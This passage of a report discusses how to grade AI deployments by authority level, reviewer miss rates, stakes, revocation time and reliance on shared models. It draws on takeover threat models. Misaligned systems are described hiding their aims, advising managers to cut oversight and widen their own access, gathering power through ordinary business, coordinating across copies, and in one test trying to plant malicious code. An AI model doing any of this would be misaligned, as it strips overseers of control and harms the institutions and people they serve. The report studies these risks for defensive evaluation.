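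The ranking can reverse before anyone is suspicious. Carlsmith points out that misaligned systems with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of detection. An adviser could use that time to recommend dropping the clerk's review because it finds few errors, choosing a cheaper monitoring product, or giving the system a broader login to save time. The evidence that AI can out-argue champion debaters makes this more worrying. Each recommendation might be sensible, but a manager who accepted them all would have turned an adviser into a system that acts without review.

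The recipient of the advice therefore matters. A memo to the clerk about one blood test affects one refusal, while a memo to the board about how much to check the AI system affects the system's own starting position.

Suspicion doesn't always lead people to act. Carlsmith expects the first misaligned systems to be weak ones that people catch, and he thinks these incidents could prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But he warns that people may correct the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. A developer who penalises a model for lying may train it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He compares the problem to climate change, which scientists first calculated in 1896 and governments still haven't solved. An institution that suspects its system but needs six months to replace it has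 a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### Actions that nobody would approve

Human approval protects an institution best when a misaligned system needs to do something that looks wrong, such as copying itself to outside servers or moving the insurer's reserves to an unknown account. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried, without authorization, to get malicious code into a real software project. A human maintainer reviewed contributions to the project, and the institute reported no harm.

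Approval of this kind has to involve real review. Even a weak reviewer will probably stop at least one bad action in a series of ten, but a system that can choose its plan will choose one with few suspicious steps.

A misaligned system might seek power without taking any single action that a reviewer should reject. Carlsmith notes that its main route to power could be peaceful, for example by selling goods and services that people want. A person reviewing those actions one by one would see a profitable contract, a sensible purchase of computing power and a well-argued budget, and she would be right to approve each of them by any standard the company gives her. The danger comes from their combined effect, which no single reviewer sees. Testing her with planted errors would not reveal the problem, because she could catch all of them and still miss it.

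The value of requiring approval therefore depends on how an AI system could seize power. If it would have to act suddenly and blatantly, real approval is a strong barrier, and the line between approval and unreviewed action is the most important one on the scale. If it could gain power through ordinary business, requiring approval is little safer than allowing unreviewed action, and limits on how much one system may own or run would do more good.

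### Copies with the same aims

An insurer's AI system controls very little, but a thousand insurers may use the same one. If the copies share an aim and can act together, their spending limits add up. At $20,000 a day per insurer, a misaligned model used by all 1,000 could spend $20 million a day. If the insurers bought in equal numbers from ten developers whose models had unrelated aims, one misaligned model could spend $2 million a day.

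Carlsmith thinks copies of an AI system might coordinate much better than groups of people, and that even systems with fairly different aims could cooperate against humans. Barnett expects less unity, because companies adapt models for their own purposes, which could change the models' aims, and because even identical copies might each favour themselves. Forethought describes how someone could spread shared aims on purpose. The head of an AI company could have obedient AI systems build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty to the systems the army buys.

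The argument that unreviewed action matters most depends more than the others on AI systems sharing aims, because almost no single institution has enough automated authority to threaten the world. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume shared aims. They argue that even systems in fierce competition can push people out, as long as each system does better by ignoring them.

Heavy use of a single model makes shared aims more likely, but it can also make withdrawal simpler. One order reached every user of Fable 5, whereas withdrawing models from ten developers would take ten orders. This advantage disappears if users switch to another model with the same fault. During the June shutdown, a customer's easiest replacement was probably another Anthropic model. That was adequate for a flaw in one model's safeguards, but it would be a poor choice if the problem were an aim that the developer's training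 had given to all its models. A fallback counts fully towards revocation time only if it uses another developer's model or has people do the work.

### How large the gap in capability is

A system with a large enough lead in capability could make up for any access that people withhold from it. People disagree about how large that lead would have to be, and the answer differs between digital access and physical power.

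Computer access seems the easier of the two to acquire. According to the House committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. An insurer with weak security can't rely on its policy manual to keep such a model out of the payments account. But as Carlsmith says of hacking generally, an attack has to be judged against the defences of its own time, and defenders will have AI too.

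Physical power takes longer to acquire than passwords. In Kokotajlo's comparison, all of 1939 Germany goes back to 1910, including its factories, soldiers and fuel. An AI project with a 30-year lead in knowledge would have the designs but not the factories. Carlsmith observes that some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, that chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that construction on this scale is hard to hide. A system that already ran automated factories and laboratories without review could skip much of that. Starting position therefore still matters somewhat at a lead large enough to make an insurer's login worthless, and stops mattering only when a system can get factories or people to work for it as easily as it gets passwords.

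### Which level matters under which assumptions

The same grades can be alarming or almost irrelevant, depending on what someone believes about these points.

| Assumption | Level that helps a misaligned system most | What to record with the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The system's lead is modest and the conflict is open | Unreviewed action over things that are slow to replace | What it controls, and the revocation time |
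| The system can stay hidden for years | Advice to people who decide on its access and oversight | Who gets the advice, and their other sources |
| Competition moves decisions to AI and nobody seizes anything | All three, added up over many institutions | Whether people could still do the work |
| A human leader gives unlawful orders | Unreviewed execution of orders the leader has approved | How many people could refuse |
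| The system's lead is very large | None in particular | The security around the model itself |

Unreviewed action has the strongest case for the top rank. It helps under every assumption except the last, and it is the only level that still helps the system after people stop trusting it. The case is strong only when the system has authority over money, computing power, weapons or infrastructure that an institution cannot quickly take back. An AI system that pays small medical bills without review, and that the insurer could replace in a week, has a weak starting position.

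Human approval belongs in the middle of the scale only if the reviewer would stop a blatantly improper action. Nominal approval gives a system nearly the same opportunities as unreviewed action, and the system also benefits from having a person's name on the record. However, the reviewer could start refusing if she became suspicious, provided she still knows how to judge a claim.

Advice is the hardest level to place. Most advice can stay at the bottom because people can stop using it immediately. The exception is advice about how much authority AI systems should have and who should check them, because a misaligned adviser could use it to gain higher levels of authority without breaking a rule. At the claims office, the system's memos to the clerk would keep their low grade, but a grader should flag its memo to the board on whether the insurer still needs clerks.

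## Combining the grades of several deployments

Anyone who has graded several hundred decisions will usually have to summarise them, because a minister or board wants to know where to look first and would prefer a single number. Business analysts already score companies in roughly this way.

### An index built for investors

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, scores companies on how far they have adopted AI. One question in the survey behind the index asks what share of a company's recurring decisions AI recommends or makes:

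| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| People make all of them | 1 |
| AI assists with under 10% | 3 |
| AI recommends 10–30%, and a person must approve | 5 |
| 30–55% are automated, and people can override | 7 |
| Over 55% are fully automated, and people review only exceptions | 9 |

Each answer combines a level of authority with a share of decisions, so some companies fit none of them. For example, no answer describes a company where AI recommends 80% of decisions and people approve every one. The index also has a separate scoring guide with different cut-offs, 20–40% for 5 points and over 60% for 9. A company that has fully automated 58% of its decisions gets 9 points under the survey but fewer under the guide.

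Barr built the index for private equity firms, consultants and executives who want to estimate how much money a company could make by using more AI. It measures the gap between what the company does now and the best its industry could do with current AI. A higher score means more progress. The index does not count losses from AI failures or cyberattacks, though Barr thinks a later version should.

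The points may be useful for that purpose. Scores reconstructed for 2021 put ten companies in much the same order as the later change in their profit margins, though Barr warns that such a small sample cannot show that AI was the cause. But the points are a poor measure of an AI system's strategic position. On another question in the decision-automation part of the survey, a company gets 9 points if its board has a committee on AI risk. An investor has reason to value that, but better oversight should not raise the score in a measure of AI's authority.

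Averaging also gives little weight to the question about decisions. The question is one of four in its part of the survey, and the index averages six such parts, so it counts for one twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company that went from approving AI recommendations to full automation would gain 4 points on the question but only 0.17 on its overall score out of ten, well within the index's typical margin of error of 0.45. It would gain as much by turning its compulsory AI courses into an AI academy with outside partners.

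Barr also requires evidence for any answer worth 7 or 9, and otherwise caps the score for that answer at 5. The cap stops managers from exaggerating to investors. If a regulator used the same rule, a company that had automated nearly everything could keep its score down by documenting none of it.

### Why levels cannot be averaged

Even an index designed to measure authority would be misleading if it averaged levels. The levels form an ordinal scale, in which unreviewed action ranks above approval and approval above advice, but the distances between them are undefined. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows Stevens's classification, under which ordinal values can be ranked but not added or multiplied. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security, suggests replacing the numbers with letters and asking what B times C would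 mean.

Suppose two insurers each use AI for two kinds of decision. Northern's system advises on refusals and makes payments unreviewed. Southern's system needs human approval for both. Their average levels depend on which numbers stand for the three levels:

| Advice, approval, unreviewed | Northern | Southern | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | Northern |
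| 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | Southern |

All three sets of numbers keep the levels in the right order, and neither insurer has changed anything. Published scales also disagree about which insurer has the higher average. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, advice is level 3 or 4, approval is level 5, and acting without reporting unless asked is level 8, so Northern would average 5.5 or 6 and Southern 5. On Feng and colleagues' five levels, Northern would average 3 or 3.5 and Southern 4.

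Multiplying ranks can cause worse trouble. Risk managers often rate a hazard's frequency and severity, then look up the combination in a grid. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. A grid from an American military standard rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

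A grader can still count how many decisions are at each level, or report the median. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) calls the median a blunt tool when a scale has few steps. If 60 of an insurer's kinds of decision require approval and 59 go unreviewed, its median is approval, the same as if all 119 required approval. The counts are better, but they give a mistaken server restart the same weight as a mistaken national budget.

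### Three deployments with invented numbers

To compare deployments, a grader needs quantities that can be multiplied. The miss rate can be, since a rate of 0.8 lets through twice as many bad proposals as a rate of 0.4. Stakes can be too, if the grader measures them as the harm from one bad decision, in a common unit. In this example, all the numbers are invented, and one unit is the harm from restarting the wrong server.

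| Deployment | Level | Miss rate | Stakes | Miss rate × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a finance ministry | Advisory use | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| Insurance claims system | Weak approval | 0.86 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Server-restart agent | Unreviewed action | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The server agent ranks first by level and the adviser last, but ranking by miss rate times stakes reverses the order. Ministry officials follow 40% of the adviser's wrong recommendations, and each one they follow does fifty times as much harm as a bad restart.

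Suppose the ministry gives its officials an independent forecast and time to read it, and the adviser's miss rate falls to 0.1. The adviser's figure drops to 5, below the claims system's 8.6, though its level and stakes haven't changed. The ranking of the two deployments reverses when the adviser's miss rate is about 0.17.

The ministry would need a large test to show that it had got below that point. If officials followed 2 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from 3% to 30%, and the adviser's figure could be between 1.4 and 15. If they followed 10 of 100, the range would narrow to between 2.8 and 8.7, which still slightly overlaps the claims system's range of 8.2 to 8.9 if the insurer planted 400 errors.

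Stakes are usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If one bad piece of budget advice were worth 20 units instead of 50, the original adviser would score 8 and rank below the claims system. A grader should therefore give the source of the number, such as the money lost in past mistakes, and report a range for it too. Rating stakes from 1 to 5 and then multiplying would repeat the mistake made with the fuel leaks.

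The stakes of a decision also depend on what the report is meant to assess. A bad server restart does little harm, but a login that controls a company's servers might be very useful to a misaligned system that wanted to copy itself. For a report on strategic position, the grader should estimate how much the system would gain from a decision, which may be far more than the institution would lose.

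#### How often bad proposals arrive

Miss rate times stakes is the expected harm from one bad proposal, and it leaves out how many bad proposals there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of each system's proposals are bad, and that each month the adviser makes 10 recommendations, the claims system proposes 240 refusals and the agent restarts 3,000 servers. The server agent then ranks first again, with an expected harm of 30 units per month, followed by the claims system with about 21 and the adviser with 2.

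An institution planning for ordinary mistakes should use the monthly figures. They are less useful for planning against a misaligned system, which can choose when to make a bad proposal and may need only one to succeed. Past error rates are a poor basis for predicting how many bad proposals such a system will make, and the figure for a single proposal is a better guide.

### Keeping revocation time in its own column

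The time needed to withdraw a system and replace its work also matters, because a misaligned system can keep acting until then. One could multiply each deployment's grade by that number of days. Suppose the ministry could replace its adviser in 3 days and the insurer could replace its claims system in 42. The server company would need 60 days, because it has closed its night shift and would have to hire a new one.

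| Deployment | Miss rate × stakes | Revocation time | Everything multiplied | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 20 | 3 days | 60 | A |
| Claims system | 8.6 | 42 days | 361 | A |
| Server agent | 1 | 60 days | 60 | B |

The adviser and the server agent now both score 60, but for opposite reasons that the scores don't show. The ministry's adviser could do serious harm but is easy to replace, so the ministry should improve its officials' ability to spot bad advice. The server agent does little harm per mistake, but the company depends on it and should train some people to restart servers.

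This problem also arises in a common engineering method that multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and how hard a fault is to detect. A 2026 report on quality checks in radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, notes that many combinations of ratings can give the same product, and that a larger product need not mean a higher risk. Krisper objects that making a hazard easier to detect can greatly reduce its score without reducing its severity.

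Multiplying by revocation time has a similar flaw. If the ministry could replace its adviser in 35 seconds, the adviser's score would fall from 60 to less than 0.01, even though a bad budget that had already passed would do the same damage. Multiplying by days makes sense only if harm builds up steadily until someone stops the system.

### One model in many places

The adviser and the claims system both use model A, so a fault in that model could affect both at once. Their figures add up to 28.6 units for one bad proposal in each. They can be added because they are in the same units, but the total doesn't show how likely the two failures are to happen together.

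Whether faults are independent matters much more when there are many deployments. Suppose 1,000 insurers use AI systems, and each system has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, about ten insurers will have one each year, and there will almost never be more than 30. If all 1,000 use one model and the fault is in the model, all of them will have it in one year out of 100, and none will in the other 99. The average is ten insurers a year in both cases, but a regulator could probably cope with faults at ten insurers and not at 1,000 at once.

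Each insurer may be acting sensibly when it picks the most accurate model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

#### Different developers, similar mistakes

Buying models from different developers does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did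 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable and correctly rejected. But if one model misjudged an applicant, the others would have been more likely to misjudge them too.

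*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters of the same quality. A ministry that checked its AI adviser against two rival models would therefore gain much less than two independent opinions.

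Part of that correlation would exist even without any dependence. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong, whether or not they learned from the same data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other. The amount of dependence a researcher finds therefore varies with the baseline level of agreement they assume for independent models.

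This weakens the claim that models share hidden flaws, but it doesn't justify assuming that their failures are independent. If ten insurers' systems all fail on the same difficult claims, all ten insurers refuse those patients, whatever the reason. None of these studies tested whether models share aims, which would matter more in a contest for power than shared mistakes on exam questions.

#### Losing a shared model

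Institutions that share a model can also lose it at the same time, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister took the shutdown as a warning about relying on too few models. A claims office's estimate that it could hire clerks in six weeks may not hold if other insurers lose the same model and need clerks in the same month.

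Customers did not all regain access to the models at the same time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned through Anthropic's own platforms while Anthropic was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. Only some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 by then. A grader should therefore record how an institution accesses its model as well as which model it uses.

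The safest way to combine deployments is to group them by model, add up the stakes within each group, and report what would happen if the whole group failed or disappeared at once. A second grouping by developer would cover faults that several models from one company might share.

### The form of a usable report

A report on many deployments should have one entry for each kind of decision. An entry for the invented claims system could look like this:

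| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refusing a claim |
| Level | Human approval under the rules, graded as weak approval |
| Miss rate | 86%, range 82% to 89%, from 400 planted errors |
| Stakes | 10 units for each wrongful refusal, based on past complaints |
| Reversibility | The insurer can pay later, but the patient may have gone without the test |
| Revocation time | Ten minutes to switch off, 42 days to replace |
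| Model | Model A through a cloud service, also used by the finance ministry |
| Last check | September 14, 2026, on the current model version |

Reversibility applies to decisions a system has already made and revocation time to its future decisions, so they need separate lines. An insurer that switches its system off in ten minutes still has to deal with last week's refusals.

The date is there because reviewers' skills fade. Bara (2026) warns in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, that the rate at which experienced staff detect AI errors "declines silently" over months of reduced practice. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field. A check from two years ago may also have covered reviewers who have since left the company.

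If a board wants only one page, the page can give the number of decisions at each level, the few entries with the highest miss rate times stakes, the longest revocation times, and the totals for each shared model. A decision that appears in more than one of these lists is a good one to start with.

### Signs of a bad grade

Some faults are visible without repeating the grader's work:

- The levels come from policy documents or the seller's brochure, and nobody has compared them with the logs.
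- Nobody has planted any errors, and the report offers an approval rate instead.
- The miss rate has no range, or the report does not give the number of planted cases.
- One level covers a whole product or company. This usually means that someone has averaged, or has graded the best-supervised decision and stopped there.
- The stakes are points on a scale of 1 to 5, and the grader has multiplied them by something.
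- The revocation time covers only the switch-off. "Ten minutes" is a suspicious entry for any system that does the work of several people.
- The fallback is another model from the same developer.
- The last check was on an earlier version of the model.
- Two graders working separately would probably disagree. In a pilot of Barr's index, two teams of analysts agreed less on decision automation than on more objective items such as data infrastructure, partly because companies rarely disclose how many decisions they automate.

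Leaving an entry blank is less of a problem than inventing one. If an insurer has never tested its clerks, a grader who filled the gap with an industry average would make it look as if the clerks had been tested, and would remove the insurer's main reason to test them.
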